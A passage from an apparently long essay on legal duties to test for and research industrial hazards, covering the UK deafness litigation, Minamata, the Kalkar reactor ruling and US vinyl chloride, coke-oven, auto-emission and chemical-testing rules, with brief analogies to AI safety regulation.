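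Kerr and Clarke, who dissented, thought employers should have acted from the late 1970s. Kerr pointed out that the code the employers relied on had also warned them that noise below 90 decibels would hurt some workers. It did not state how many or how badly, but a prudent employer would have wanted to know, and from 1976 could have found out by using the British standard. Kerr thought employers had to ask how to avoid foreseeable harm, but one of Courtaulds' own expert witnesses admitted that his advice had covered only how to comply with the code. Inglis had found that cost was no excuse, because ear protection was cheap.

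The dissent is more persuasive on the facts. Mance's figures show that somebody had to draw a line, but Inglis had found that the risk was minimal below 85 decibels and accelerated above it, which is a reason to draw the line at 85. The majority's best point is that it would be unfair to hold employers liable when government inspectors had told them, in effect, that they were doing enough. For example, a factory inspector measured 89 decibels at Pretty Polly in 1975 and made no recommendations.

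Dyson accepted that following a code may not be a defence if heavy lobbying has weakened the code, if apathy has prevailed throughout the field, or if the code has fallen behind the science. But the majority's decision relieved average employers of much of the testing duty. Inglis said that they did not have to ask who was at risk in their factories or how big the risk was, and none of them had asked. In *Borel*, by contrast, the American judges criticised asbestos manufacturers for never checking whether the recommended dust limits were accurate.

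The research duty was largely not at issue in the case. Baker's lawyer accepted that no amount of further research would have changed the code's conclusions about risk. Public laboratories had already done the research, and the dispute was about how employers should have acted on it.

The judges also disagreed about the Factories Act. The Court of Appeal had treated safety as independent of what people know, a little like the New Jersey judges in *Beshada*. An employer could still plead that guarding against an unknowable danger was not reasonably practicable. The majority in the Supreme Court held that safety depends on the knowledge and standards of the time. Clarke objected that employers are better placed than workers to investigate risks and to insure against unforeseeable ones, and that one purpose of such laws is to give employers every incentive to investigate.

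### What made the two large companies different

Courtaulds had a legal department, medical officers and, from early 1983, a noise committee. That year its lawyers and medical officer circulated a memorandum strongly recommending ear protectors for noise between 85 and 90 decibels. The company had also opposed the European proposal of 1982, arguing that it would cost too much, not that the noise was harmless. Inglis concluded that a company that had taken part in that debate could not claim ignorance of the facts.

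At Pretty Polly the evidence was a table produced by the work studies department in December 1982. It gave the percentage of workers at risk of hearing damage after forty years of exposure: none at 80 decibels, 10 per cent at 85 and 21 per cent at 90. Its author had copied the figures from the international standard, which any other company could have bought.

Size and expert staff made a firm more likely to look into the matter, but its legal duty depended on what management understood. The distinction was a fine one at Quantum. Its group risk manager knew about the 1982 proposal, and in 1983 an insurer's survey of one factory suggested ear protection wherever noise exceeded 87 decibels. But the factories ran largely independently, with no central safety department, and Inglis found that nobody there had considered how great the risk was below 90 decibels. The Court of Appeal thought it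 irrational to treat Quantum more leniently than the other two, but the Supreme Court restored Inglis's finding because the evidence allowed it.

Guy Warwick had fewer than 400 employees, and there was no evidence that anyone there had heard of the code, but it was held to the same date as other average employers. English negligence law therefore has no separate standard for large companies, whereas the European Union's code for AI developers expressly makes allowances for small ones.

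Mance, who gave the leading judgment, did not think that Courtaulds and Pretty Polly should have been treated differently. He accepted that a firm should do more if its resources or diligence lead it to relevant fresh knowledge. But these companies had only read what was public and formed a stricter view of it. He wrote that Inglis had blamed them for "ploughing a lone furrow but not doing so deeply enough".

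Dyson and Saville disagreed with Mance, so Inglis's dates stood. Dyson reasoned that the companies were liable because they had recognised that the official limit was no longer acceptable. Counting the two dissenters, who would have held every employer liable even earlier, four of the five judges thought the large companies should have been protecting these workers by 1985. The official summary of the judgment does not mention that Mance disagreed. Solicitors Journal's *Factory fit* describes the resulting rule as covering employers with an above-average "appreciation of the publicly available knowledge", as well as those who know more than the public does.

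Dyson's view is easier to defend. The code protected average employers because they could reasonably believe that the remaining risk was acceptable. A company whose own medical officer has advised otherwise can hardly claim the same protection.

### Liable sooner for knowing more

Inglis admitted that it was "not attractive" for employers with safety departments to be worse off than those who "wallow in relative ignorance", but thought this was inevitable under a test that depends on what each employer understood. By October 1984 Courtaulds was aiming to have 80 per cent of the affected workers accept ear protection by the end of 1985, yet it became potentially liable five years before competitors that had done nothing.

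Courtaulds, however, was liable for failing to act on what it knew, not for knowing it. A company that learns of a danger and offers protection in time is not liable under the rule, and Inglis gave these two companies two years to do so. Without the rule, a firm could knowingly let its workers go deaf for as long as its competitors remained ignorant. The duty to keep up with developing knowledge also limits how long a firm can benefit from ignorance.

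That answers the complaint of unfairness, but firms still have an incentive to avoid finding out, because five years is a long time to be free of liability. This problem is not limited to noise. The rule is also hard on the employees of firms that do not investigate. Two people with the same hearing loss from the same level of noise in 1987 could have had different rights because only one of their employers had a noise committee.

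The injured person must also prove what the company knew. In St John's Buildings' *Briggs v RHM*, a later deafness claim, the claimant argued that her employers had greater than average knowledge, but the judge had no evidence that they did, or from what date. The dissenters' approach would have avoided much of this difficulty by requiring every employer to use the published tables.

### A statutory duty to do research

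Parliament had already imposed a more direct obligation on the companies that make industrial equipment. Under section 6 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*, anyone who designs or manufactures an article for use at work must carry out, or arrange for others to carry out, "any necessary research" to discover any risks to health or safety that the design or article may create and, so far as is reasonably practicable, to eliminate or minimise them. Manufacturers of substances for use at work have a similar duty. A separate duty of testing and examination also applies to importers and suppliers, who do not have to do research.

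In section 6, the phrase "so far as is reasonably practicable" qualifies the manufacturer's duty to remove a risk, but not the duty to look for it. Only the word "necessary" limits the duty to look, and the Act does not define it. The section sets no lower standard for small firms.

Despite its name, the duty is mostly a testing duty in the sense used here, because it covers only the risks of the firm's own product. Under the Act, a firm also need not repeat research that others have done if it is reasonable to rely on their results. The maker of a knitting machine in the late 1970s would have had to find out how loud it was, but could have relied on Burns and Robinson for what that noise does to the ear. If nobody had done that research, "necessary research" might have included it, and the duty would then have required new general knowledge. The Act does not specify how far a single manufacturer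 must then go, or whether several may share the cost, although the words "arrange for" could cover joint studies.

Section 6 would not have helped Baker against her employer, which used the machines but did not make them. She could not have sued the manufacturer under it either, because section 47 of the Act rules out civil claims for breach of these general duties, though a breach is a criminal offence. In 2003 the House of Lords considered section 6 in *R (Junttan Oy) v Bristol Magistrates' Court*, a case about the prosecution of a machinery maker, but it concerned the duty to make machinery safe, not the duty to do research.

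Unlike a claimant seeking damages, a prosecutor under section 6 does not have to connect the missing research to an injury, because failing to do the research is itself the offence. But the prosecutor must persuade a court that the research was necessary, which may be difficult when nobody knows what it would have found.

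## Minamata and the Kalkar reactor: when doubt about safety forbids operation

In the early 1970s two Japanese courts held that a chemical company had to investigate its waste, and had to stop operating if there was reason to doubt the waste's safety. A few years later Germany's Federal Constitutional Court interpreted the country's nuclear law similarly, but there the doubt counted against a company before it started operating. Under either rule, nobody has to prove what the missing research would have found.

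### Mercury in the bay

In the 1950s people in the fishing villages around Minamata Bay, in southern Japan, began to shake violently and lose their sight and control of their bodies. Fujikura writes in *Litigation, Administrative Relief and Political Settlement for Compensating Victims of Pollution* that neighbours shunned the sick because they feared the disease was contagious. The cause was methylmercury, a by-product of making the industrial chemical acetaldehyde. The Chisso company's Minamata plant discharged it into the bay, where it built up in the fish the villagers ate.

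A hospital reported the epidemic to the local health centre on 1 May 1956. According to *A Social History of Minamata Disease* (2022), scientists from Kumamoto University had ruled out contagion by the end of that year and suspected heavy metal poisoning from fish and shellfish. In 1957 the director of the health centre, Hasuo Itō, fed seafood from the bay to cats, and they developed symptoms similar to the patients'. The university team did not identify organic mercury as the poison until July 1959.

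Chisso's waste came under suspicion in 1956, but the company denied responsibility and kept the plant running. Upham's *Litigation and Moral Consciousness in Japan* recounts that at the end of 1959 Chisso signed agreements with victims in which they gave up all future claims. The largest payment was $833. The government did not accept that Chisso was to blame until September 1968, and a timeline in *Health & Chemicals*, from Japan's Ministry of the Environment, shows that Chisso stopped making acetaldehyde only that year.

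By then the disease had appeared in Niigata, where the Showa Denko company used the same process. University researchers named its factory as the probable source in 1966. According to the United Nations University, government departments with ties to industry responded by promoting rival theories, cutting research funds and pressing the researchers to avoid publicity. The Niigata victims sued in 1967, and a group from Minamata sued Chisso in 1969.

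### The argument about the specific poison

The victims had to prove negligence under article 709 of the Civil Code, which meant showing that the companies could have foreseen the harm. The companies replied that they could not have foreseen their plants producing this particular poison, and so had broken no duty.

Both courts rejected the argument. The Niigata District Court ruled against Showa Denko in September 1971. The Kumamoto District Court ruled against Chisso on 20 March 1973 and awarded 937 million yen (then over $3 million) to 138 plaintiffs. Fujikura summarises both courts' reasoning together. A chemical plant uses large quantities of dangerous materials, so its wastewater is very likely to contain harmful substances that nobody has predicted. The company must therefore use "the best knowledge and technology" to find out whether such substances are present and how they might affect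 plants, animals and people. If harm appears or there is doubt about safety, the company must suspend operations immediately and take the fullest preventive measures.

The judges also considered what would follow if the companies were right. A firm would have to act only once somebody had identified the exact chemical, usually after it had made people ill. Until then, the neighbours would have to tolerate the discharge as subjects of what the courts called "human experiments".

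In an ordinary negligence case such as Doughty's, the duty follows from foreseeability. The Japanese courts reversed this order by treating the general hazards of chemical manufacturing as enough to create a duty to investigate. A company could then hardly rely on ignorance that a proper investigation would have removed. The American judges in *Borel* had used constructive knowledge in a similar way, but the asbestos manufacturers at least knew which material to study, whereas Chisso and Showa Denko said they could not have known that the material they needed to study existed.

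The Japanese courts also described the danger more broadly than an English judge might have. Pearce had treated a splash of molten salt and an eruption as different dangers. The Japanese judges required only that a company could foresee that its toxic waste might injure people living nearby, whichever chemical caused the injury. Almost any chemical company could foresee that, so few could rely on the defence.

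Chisso's duty to stop began in July 1959 at the earliest if it depended on knowing the specific poison. If reasonable doubt was enough, the duty began by the end of 1956, when scientists suspected the fish, or at the latest when Itō's cats fell ill. Showa Denko would probably have lost under either test. When the Niigata outbreak came to light in 1965, the best existing knowledge already covered the danger, because the Kumamoto scientists had announced their findings about the same process six years earlier.

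The courts imposed mostly a duty to test, since it concerned the company's own waste. Chisso could have repeated Itō's experiment using its wastewater and a few cats. Identifying the compound was closer to general research and took a university team about three years. But a company that could not settle the doubt had to stop operating, so it hardly mattered whether the law also expected it to do that research.

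The courts took a similar approach to proof of causation. Victims could use circumstantial evidence to show what had poisoned them and how it had reached them, provided that their account was consistent with the science. Once they had traced the poison as far as the factory, the company had to prove that it was not the source. Fujikura concludes that the courts in essence imposed strict liability while still using the language of negligence. A company could in principle escape liability by investigating with the best methods and finding no reason for doubt, but this would be difficult because the judges assumed from the start that the waste probably contained something harmful.

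### The three German grades

The German case concerned the SNR-300 at Kalkar, a fast-breeder reactor designed to produce new plutonium fuel as it ran. Its core was to hold about 900 kilograms of plutonium. In December 1972 the authorities granted the first partial construction permit, and the owner of a farm within a mile of the site sued. The higher administrative court of North Rhine-Westphalia thought parliament should have set more concrete conditions for such a reactor, and asked the Constitutional Court whether the Atomic Energy Act was valid. On 8 August 1978 that court unanimously upheld the Act. It ruled on the licensing standard and did not decide whether the reactor was safe.

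Under section 7 of the Act, the authorities could license a reactor only if the operator "takes every necessary precaution in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology" (*Kalkar Case 1*, translated in Kommers 1997). The judges explained how much this required by comparing it with two weaker standards in German law.

The lowest grade, used in a 1968 law on machinery safety, is the "generally recognised rules of technology". To apply it, a regulator only has to find out what most practitioners accept, which roughly corresponds to best practice. The court said such rules have the disadvantage of always lagging behind new technology.

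The next grade, the "state of technology", covers the most advanced methods, even if the trade has not generally accepted them or proved them in practice. German pollution law used this standard. At this grade, the regulator has to enter the engineers' disputes and decide which precautions are necessary and suitable, rather than simply count opinions. Kommers translates the term as "state of the art", a phrase that European AI law also uses. Switzerland has the same three grades. BAFU's *Rechtsgutachten Stand der Technik*, a legal opinion for the federal environment office, adds that firms must be able to use the method on economically acceptable terms, so cost limits what a regulator can demand at this grade.

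The Atomic Energy Act used the strictest standard, the "state of science and technology". Under this standard, the regulator must require whatever precautions the latest scientific knowledge shows to be necessary, and must take a position when experts disagree.

Suppose most factories that emit a toxic gas use a filter that removes 90 per cent of it, while a pilot plant has a new one that removes 99 per cent. Scientists have shown that neighbours will fall ill unless a filter removes 99.9 per cent, which no filter can yet do. Under the lowest grade, a new factory may open with the ordinary filter. Under the middle grade, it must use the new one if the price is acceptable. Under the highest grade, it cannot open.

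The court said explicitly that the authorities must not grant a licence if engineers cannot yet build the precaution that science requires, and that what is technically possible today does not limit what the law may demand. The English extracts omit this passage, but it appears in the Chinese translation published by Taiwan's Judicial Yuan. Under this rule, an applicant who argued that nobody knew how to build a necessary precaution would be giving the regulator a reason to refuse the licence.

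The court also defended the vagueness of the standard. Exact safety figures in the statute would have gone out of date, and the court thought this would reduce safety. The British noise code, with its fixed limit of 90 decibels, supports the point. An open standard becomes stricter as knowledge improves, without a new law, but only if the regulator keeps up with the science.

### The risk that remains

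The highest grade does not require certainty. The court held that the Act barred the authorities from licensing a reactor whose construction or operation would injure people in breach of their constitutional rights (residual damage), but allowed them to license one even if they could not completely exclude a future accident (residual risk). The probability of an accident had to be as low as possible, and the more serious the consequences would be, the lower it had to be.

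The court asked whether harm to life, health and property was practically excluded according to the state of science and technology. It called this a standard of "practical reason" and gave no figures. Engineers estimate the chance of an accident from past experience, or from simulations where they have too little experience, and new evidence can always prove the estimates wrong. The court attributed the remaining uncertainty to the limits of human knowledge and held that all citizens must bear it as a burden of living in society.

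Unlike Hand's formula, the standard does not on its face let a firm leave out a necessary precaution because it costs too much. In a lecture on technical risk in German law, *Das technische Risiko als Rechtsproblem*, Marburger (1981) reports that some lawyers thought cost irrelevant to preventing real dangers and relevant only to precautions against smaller risks. He agreed that cost is irrelevant when the danger is clear, but pointed out that dangers and smaller risks differ only in degree, so somebody has to decide which risks count as dangers.

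To guard against dangers it had not foreseen, Parliament also let the authorities refuse a licence because of special circumstances, even if the applicant met every condition in section 7. The upper house had asked for this discretion because nuclear power was new. The Constitutional Court accepted it, although in most other fields an applicant who meets the legal conditions has a right to a licence.

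### Paying afterwards or waiting beforehand

The Japanese courts judged companies that had poisoned people, while the German standard applied before a reactor ran, when there were no victims and possibly nothing wrong with the reactor. In both countries, a company that did not know whether its plant was safe bore much of the cost of not knowing, through damages or lost income from a plant it could not open. A safety case, a structured argument that an AI system is safe enough to use, places a comparable burden on the system's developer.

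Neither rule requires a company to do general research, but both can make research worth paying for. Under Hand's formula, a single firm rarely has to pay for a study that benefits its whole trade. But if a firm cannot operate without the study's results, it will compare the cost with the value of its entire business, and it may well pay. It may also wait for a competitor to pay first, since neither rule divides the cost among firms.

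Judging companies afterwards cannot protect the people already harmed. The Kumamoto court ruled almost seventeen years after the hospital's report, so its duty to stop operating when safety is in doubt came too late for the people who ate the fish in 1957. The criminal case took even longer, and the trial of Chisso's president and plant manager ended only in 1979, according to *Minamata the Irresponsibility of the Japanese State*. A later judgment published by the Courts of Japan upheld their convictions for negligently discharging mercury between September 1958 and June 1960.

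A licensing authority could have required Chisso to show in 1957 that its waste was safe, and closed the plant if the company could not. But licensing works only if officials are willing to refuse licences. Japanese officials had been slow to act even on what they knew. The Japan Times' *State to blame for Minamata disease* reported that in 2004 the Supreme Court held the state responsible for the spread of the disease after January 1960. Officials who promoted rival theories about Niigata might have accepted Chisso's assurances too.

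German courts cannot fully make up for a weak regulator either. In 1985 the Federal Administrative Court, ruling on a planned reactor at Wyhl, relied on the Kalkar decision to hold that judges should not replace the executive's assessment of disputed science with their own. *Biblis Klagebegruendung*, a court pleading about another reactor from the anti-nuclear doctors' organisation IPPNW, quotes a later summary of that ruling.

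The public paid part of the cost in both countries. Chisso and Showa Denko had paid certified victims $1,288 million by 1994, by Fujikura's figures, but Chisso came close to bankruptcy many times. Each time, the prefecture rescued it with cheap loans funded by bonds, most of which the central government bought. The German parliament had approved about 3 billion marks for developing fast-breeder reactors.

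### Would such a rule stop all new technology?

One objection is that if doubt is enough to forbid operation, no company could ever introduce anything new, because nobody can prove that a new technology is completely safe. The Constitutional Court accepted that such proof is impossible. It said that a law requiring every possible danger to be excluded would ignore the limits of human knowledge and could prevent the state from licensing any technology at all, so it adopted the less demanding standard of practical reason.

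Marburger likewise thought that demanding zero risk would amount to banning technology. But he also concluded from the constitution that the state must not allow new technologies until their risks are sufficiently controllable. The two positions are compatible because engineers can control a risk without eliminating it.

German experience suggests that an industry can operate under the highest grade of safety standard. Power companies ran reactors for decades under the Atomic Energy Act. A later Constitutional Court ruling, *Urteil BVG zum Verfassungsbeschwerdeverfahren* (2016), records that when the country gave up nuclear power, parliament fixed the reactors' remaining operating lives by statute. Parliament did not rely on the licensing standard to close them.

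Kalkar itself is a more awkward example, because politics had at least as much to do with the outcome as science did. The reactor's builders finished the plant in the mid-1980s, but the government of North Rhine-Westphalia had turned against the project and withheld further permission. The project ended in 1991 without the reactor ever producing power. The episode suggests that a standard this open gives a hostile government plenty of room to delay a project, but it does not show that an honest regulator would have refused the licence.

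Marburger also wanted regulators to count the risk of doing without a technology. He argued that if they set safety requirements for energy supply without regard to cost, they may endanger the lives they mean to protect. This is a good argument about an electricity system, but it would have done little to justify Chisso's operations, because the company's neighbours were already falling ill.

A harder problem is that a company may be able to learn whether a technology is safe only by operating it. The Federal Administrative Court suggested that running the Kalkar reactor might be the right way to gather experience of the dangers its opponents feared. The Constitutional Court also stressed that the reactor was only a prototype and that no decision on the large-scale use of breeders would come before the 1990s. A small trial can solve this problem if an accident in the trial would also be small.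 That was not obviously true of Kalkar, with 900 kilograms of plutonium in its core.

The Japanese rule is more vulnerable to the objection than the German one, because the courts did not say how much doubt is enough. German law tolerates a higher probability of harm when the harm would be minor. In Fujikura's summary of the Japanese rule, a plant must close if there is any doubt about the safety of its waste, and a rival or an anxious neighbour can always raise a doubt. The courts did not have to face this problem, because people had died or been disabled and cats had fallen ill after eating the same fish. If the doubt must rest on evidence of that kind, the rule would have required Chisso's plant to close in 1957 and allowed most other chemical works to stay open, provided their owners had tested their waste.

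## Coke ovens, car exhaust and chemicals: laws that order firms to find out

German nuclear law could keep a reactor shut until engineers had worked out how to make it safe. Governments rarely do that to factories that are already running and employ thousands of people. In the 1970s American regulators instead let the plants run but imposed limits that none of them could meet with the technology then in use. Lawyers call such limits technology-forcing rules. They do not order anyone to do research, but a firm that does none may be unable to comply.

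### The vinyl chloride limit

In January 1974 the B. F. Goodrich Company told the US government that three workers from its plant in Louisville, Kentucky, had died of angiosarcoma of the liver, a cancer that normally develops in no more than 20 to 30 people a year. The plant turned vinyl chloride, a gas, into PVC, the plastic used in pipes, flooring and records. Within months, 13 of the industry's workers were known to have died of the cancer.

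The warnings had started much earlier, as the Second Circuit recounted in *Society of the Plastics Industry, Inc. v. Occupational Safety & Health Administration* (1975). A 1949 Soviet study found liver damage in 15 of 45 workers. Dow Chemical saw liver abnormalities in animals and in 1961 recommended a limit of 50 parts per million, but the industry kept to 500. In 1970 an Italian researcher reported that very high concentrations gave rats cancer. American companies took two years to agree to pay for a study, and almost another year to sign the contract. By January 1973 European experiments had found tumours in rats at 250 parts per million. The industry kept the result confidential, and the government's occupational health institute did not learn of it until July.

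In April 1974 the Department of Labor cut the limit to 50 parts per million as an emergency measure. Four days later the laboratory running the companies' study reported that mice developed the same liver cancer at that level. In October the Department set a permanent limit of 1 part per million, averaged over eight hours, about the lowest level instruments could detect. The study, which the companies had been slow to fund, became important evidence for the permanent limit. The companies challenged that limit in court.

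The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires the Secretary of Labor to protect workers from toxic materials "to the extent feasible". The companies argued that engineers would never get exposure to vinyl chloride down to 1 part per million. They relied on a report the Department had commissioned from a consulting firm, Foster D. Snell. The consultants doubted that engineering could bring average exposure below 2 to 5 parts per million in plants that made the gas, or 10 to 15 in plants that made PVC. They estimated that the price of the gas would rise from 7.41 cents a pound to 12.71 cents if exposure had to be cut to the lowest detectable level. But the consultants had obtained most of their information by visiting the companies and their plants.

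Officials conceded that no plant had reached 1 part per million and that some jobs would stay above it in the near future. They expected plants to meet the limit for most jobs in time, perhaps with new technology. They pointed out that nobody could predict how far engineering changes would reduce exposure until plants made them.

Tom Clark, a retired Supreme Court justice sitting with the Second Circuit, rejected the challenge. He wrote that the companies needed "more faith in their own technological potentialities". They had made similar predictions about the emergency limit, then made vast improvements within weeks. Goodrich had cut average exposure in several PVC plants from 35–40 parts per million to 12–13 within months. Many companies still cleaned their reactors by sending a worker inside to chip off the residue, although others used machinery or high-pressure water. Clark held that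 the Secretary could set limits that required firms to develop new technology, and did not have to wait until it was ready.

Clark also had a more cautious reason for upholding the rule. Where engineering could not meet the limit, employers had to provide respirators, which are bulky and tiring to wear but keep the gas out of workers' lungs. Employers could therefore comply by combining respirators with whatever engineering controls they had, so he did not have to decide whether engineering alone would eventually meet the limit.

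A 1975 comment in Environmental Law Reporter, *OSHA Standards for Vinyl Chloride Plants Upheld*, noted that the opinion heavily emphasized the danger to workers. After 13 deaths and a long record of delay, the companies were in a weak position to ask a court to trust their forecasts.

### What compliance cost

Two decades later, Congress's Office of Technology Assessment compared forecasts with results in *Gauging Control Technology and Regulatory Impacts in Occupational Safety and Health* (1995). The vinyl chloride industry had complied fully within 18 months, at about a quarter of the cost the consultants had predicted. People had discussed most of the improvements beforehand, such as fixing leaks, improving ventilation and automating the work. But nobody had foreseen a new "stripping" process, which a company brought to market within a year. It made PVC production more efficient as well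 as safer. Forecasts based on existing methods leave out such inventions, so they tend to overstate the cost of technology-forcing rules that work.

Other rules from the same decade had mixed results:

| Rule | Old and new limits | Forecast cost | Actual cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vinyl chloride, 1974 | 500 to 1 part per million | About $1 billion in total | $228–278 million | Full compliance within 18 months |
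| Cotton dust in textile mills, 1978 | 1,000 to 200–750 micrograms per cubic metre | $280.3 million a year | $82.8 million a year | Feasible, largely because mills modernised |
| Lead in plants that recycle scrap, 1978 | 200 to 50 micrograms per cubic metre | About $150 million of investment | No more than $20 million | Most plants still above the old limit in 1994 |

The textile mills were replacing old machinery anyway because of foreign competition, and the new machines produced less dust, so not all of the reduction in dust was due to the rule.

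The lead recyclers spent less than expected because they did not comply. Officials had given them five years to rebuild their plants and had counted on two new ways of recovering lead. The only American plant to use one of them went bankrupt in the mid-1980s, and the other was still "on the horizon" in the 1990s. The price of lead had collapsed, which left companies with little to invest, and the agency did not press them hard. Instead of rebuilding, the companies gave workers respirators and protective clothing and improved hygiene. The rule did not produce the new technology, but it did some good, since the Office of Technology Assessment found that the amount of lead in workers' blood had fallen appreciably.

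Respirators had made the vinyl chloride limit easier to defend in court, but they gave the lead recyclers a cheap alternative to innovation. A technology-forcing rule is weak if firms can use a temporary measure to satisfy inspectors indefinitely.

### The order to do research

The Department of Labor tried to remove that alternative in its rule for coke ovens, which bake coal into fuel for blast furnaces. The ovens leak gas and tar, and people who had worked on top of them for five years or more died of lung cancer at ten times the normal rate. According to *Race and Cancer in the Steel Industry*, a historian's study of the rule, mortality was especially high among black workers.

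The 1976 rule limited exposure to 0.15 milligrams of certain particles per cubic metre of air and listed the equipment and working practices that employers had to adopt. If they did all this and were still over the limit on 20 January 1980, they had to "research, develop and implement any other engineering and work practice controls necessary" to get below it, and supply respirators in the meantime. This was almost a full research duty, because it required employers to look for safeguards that nobody had yet invented.

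The steel companies challenged both the limit and the research order. The Third Circuit upheld the limit in *American Iron and Steel Institute v. Occupational Safety and Health Administration* (1978). The Secretary had relied mainly on tests at a US Steel plant in Fairfield, Alabama, reputed to be the cleanest in the country. Only about a third of the samples there met the limit, although every type of job met it on at least one of the three days. The companies argued that if the best plant failed most of the time, older plants were unlikely to succeed, and that major changes in coke production take at least ten years.

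The judges thought this argument might have some substance. But they treated the choice of limit as a policy decision for the Secretary, and held that he had enough evidence to make it. Estimates of the annual cost ranged from $240 million to $1.28 billion. The judges accepted this because it would not cripple the industry, even if it ruined an individual employer that had lagged behind the others.

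The judges struck down the research order and explained why in only a few sentences, most of them about the wording of the Act. Section 6(b)(5) directs the Secretary to base his rules on research, demonstrations and experiments, and to consider the latest scientific data. Earlier decisions had allowed him to require technology that was not yet fully developed if it was "looming on today's horizon". But the judges found nothing in the Act that let him require each employer to research and develop new technology. They added that such an order was too speculative for anyone to assess whether it was feasible.

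The Secretary could set a limit that many plants could meet only by improving on existing methods, but he could not order them to look for those improvements. In effect, an employer that had installed the listed equipment and still exceeded the limit could keep using respirators, as the lead recyclers did.

### How far the ruling reaches

The Third Circuit was interpreting one American statute and did not hold that a research duty would be unconstitutional. It expressly declined to decide whether the order was too vague to enforce. Congress could therefore impose such a duty in clear words, as the British Parliament did when it told manufacturers of work equipment to carry out "any necessary research". The decision binds only the federal courts of one region, though others may follow it.

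The feasibility objection could apply more widely. If a statute allows an agency to impose only feasible duties, the agency has to give some idea of what a duty will involve and cost, and it can hardly do that for open-ended research. The objection would be weaker against an order to do a particular study, or against a fixed spending quota of the sort some have proposed for AI safety research, because a firm would at least know how much it had to do.

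The ruling still allows regulators to make firms test. The same rule required employers to measure exposure every three months, for each shift and each type of job. The companies objected to the frequency, but the judges upheld it. The court therefore accepted a duty to test and rejected a duty to do research in the same rule, although it did not use those terms.

Two years later the federal appeals court in Washington upheld most of the lead rule in *United Steelworkers v. Marshall*. The court required the agency to show only a reasonable possibility that a typical firm could develop and install controls to meet the limit in most of its operations. That standard gives an agency considerable power to make firms innovate, even without a research clause. But the lead recyclers' record shows that an agency can win in court and still not get the technology.

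### The car makers' agreement

If an agency can require only technology that exists or is nearly ready, it depends on someone to develop that technology. Firms in a concentrated industry can prevent this by agreeing not to compete on safety. Each firm can then truthfully say that it does what the others do and that nothing better is available.

The US Justice Department accused the car industry of such an agreement in January 1969. It sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association under the Sherman Act, which forbids conspiracies to restrain trade. Time's *Autos Cooperation or Conspiracy* reported that the government had itself encouraged the companies to work together on devices to clean up exhaust fumes. The Department alleged that since as early as 1953 they had used this cooperation to hinder and delay the devices. It said they had agreed not to compete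 in developing and installing them, or in buying patents from outsiders. The companies had shared their patents under a formal agreement since 1955. Sharing patents can spread a good idea quickly, but it also means a company gains no advantage over its rivals by having one.

A grand jury had spent eighteen months on the case without indicting anyone. After eight months of negotiation, the parties settled by a consent decree, a court order that the defendants accept without a trial. The federal court in Los Angeles approved it in October 1969 (*United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n*, 1969). States, cities and pollution control districts had asked to join the case because they wanted a finding or an admission of guilt, which would have helped them claim triple damages. The companies refused to settle on those terms, and the judge denied the requests to join. But he arranged for the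 Justice Department to hold the grand jury's evidence so that people with good cause could ask for it later.

The decree barred the companies from sharing confidential information about emission controls. It also barred them from conspiring to present a united front to regulators, according to a summary of a later order, *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc.* (1981). The second ban mattered because regulators rely on companies to tell them what is feasible. If one manufacturer admits that it can meet a limit, the others will find it hard to argue that nobody can.

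The version the court approved, the *Modified Final Judgment* (1982), barred the companies from agreeing to delay installing a device or to withhold individual statements from regulators. They had to license patents covered by the 1955 agreement free of charge to anyone who asked. The trade association had to give the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) a long list of technical reports the companies had exchanged. The judgment expressly allowed lawful joint research and was due to expire after five years.

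No court ever established that the companies had delayed the devices. Fifteen states tried to sue them in the Supreme Court after the decree, as the State of Washington's *Plaintiffs' Brief in Support of Motion for Leave to File Complaint* (1970) shows, but the justices sent them to the lower courts. In the private lawsuits that followed (*In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution*), the plaintiffs conceded that they were not trying to prove any specific delay. Proving one would have been difficult, because they would have had to show when the devices would have appeared if the companies had competed.

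The list of reports shows that by 1968 and 1969 the companies were exchanging papers on catalytic converters, which turn exhaust gases into less harmful ones. The Clean Air Amendments of 1970 required a 90 per cent cut in the main exhaust pollutants by the middle of the decade. No manufacturer could achieve that at the time. Regulators postponed the deadlines, but most new American cars had converters from the 1975 model year. Converters also need unleaded petrol, which was not widely sold in 1969, so the car makers were not the only obstacle. Still, the reports suggest that the companies knew a good deal about converters before the law gave them a strong reason to install them.

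The rule in *The T.J. Hooper* would have been little help against such an agreement, because a court cannot easily condemn a company for leaving out a device that its industry has agreed not to develop. Competition law deals with this more directly by forbidding rivals to agree that none of them will do the research, though it does not oblige any of them to do it. This may also make companies nervous about legitimate joint studies of a danger they all face, and the 1982 exemption for joint research looks like an attempt to reduce that fear.

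### American chemicals: evidence before tests

Regulators set strict limits on vinyl chloride and coke-oven gas only after workers had died. For most industrial chemicals, nobody knew whether a limit was necessary. In the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, Congress declared that manufacturers should be responsible for producing adequate data on how their chemicals affect health and the environment, but it gave the EPA a clumsy procedure for making them produce it.

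Before ordering tests on a chemical, the agency generally had to find that the chemical might present an unreasonable risk, or that people or the environment were exposed to it in substantial quantities. It also had to find that existing data were insufficient and that testing was necessary. It then had to complete a full rulemaking and defend the rule if a manufacturer sued. The agency could therefore struggle to justify ordering tests on a chemical it knew nothing about.

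The courts made this somewhat easier. In *Chemical Manufacturers Association v. EPA* (1988), the federal appeals court in Washington held that the agency needed only a more than theoretical basis for suspecting a risk, not proof that the risk was more likely than not. But each regulation still took years. In 2005 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the EPA had required tests on fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals on the market when it began its reviews in 1979.

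A manufacturer of a new chemical had to notify the agency 90 days before starting production and hand over any data it had, but it did not have to run any tests. The auditors found that only about 15 per cent of the notices contained health or safety test data.

The Act even gave firms a reason to avoid testing. A company that learned of a substantial risk had to report it to the agency at once, and the agency could use the report to justify ordering more tests or restricting sales. Without tests, a company had nothing to report. The English rule on factory noise similarly rewarded ignorance.

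In *Toxic Ignorance* (1997), the Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, sampled 100 high-volume chemicals and could not find even basic toxicity tests for 71 of them. The next year, the EPA looked for six basic kinds of data on almost 3,000 chemicals that companies made or imported in quantities of more than a million pounds a year. It found all six for 7 per cent of the chemicals and none for 43 per cent. Both surveys counted only public data, so companies may have known more than they had published, but regulators, customers and workers could not use unpublished results.

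The agency, the campaigners and the industry's trade association then set up a voluntary programme, and companies promised data on more than 2,000 chemicals. The embarrassment of a published survey may therefore have produced more data in a few years than the agency's power to order tests had in two decades. However, the programme covered only basic screening, and companies could submit existing studies or estimates instead of running new tests.

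### Europe: no data, no market

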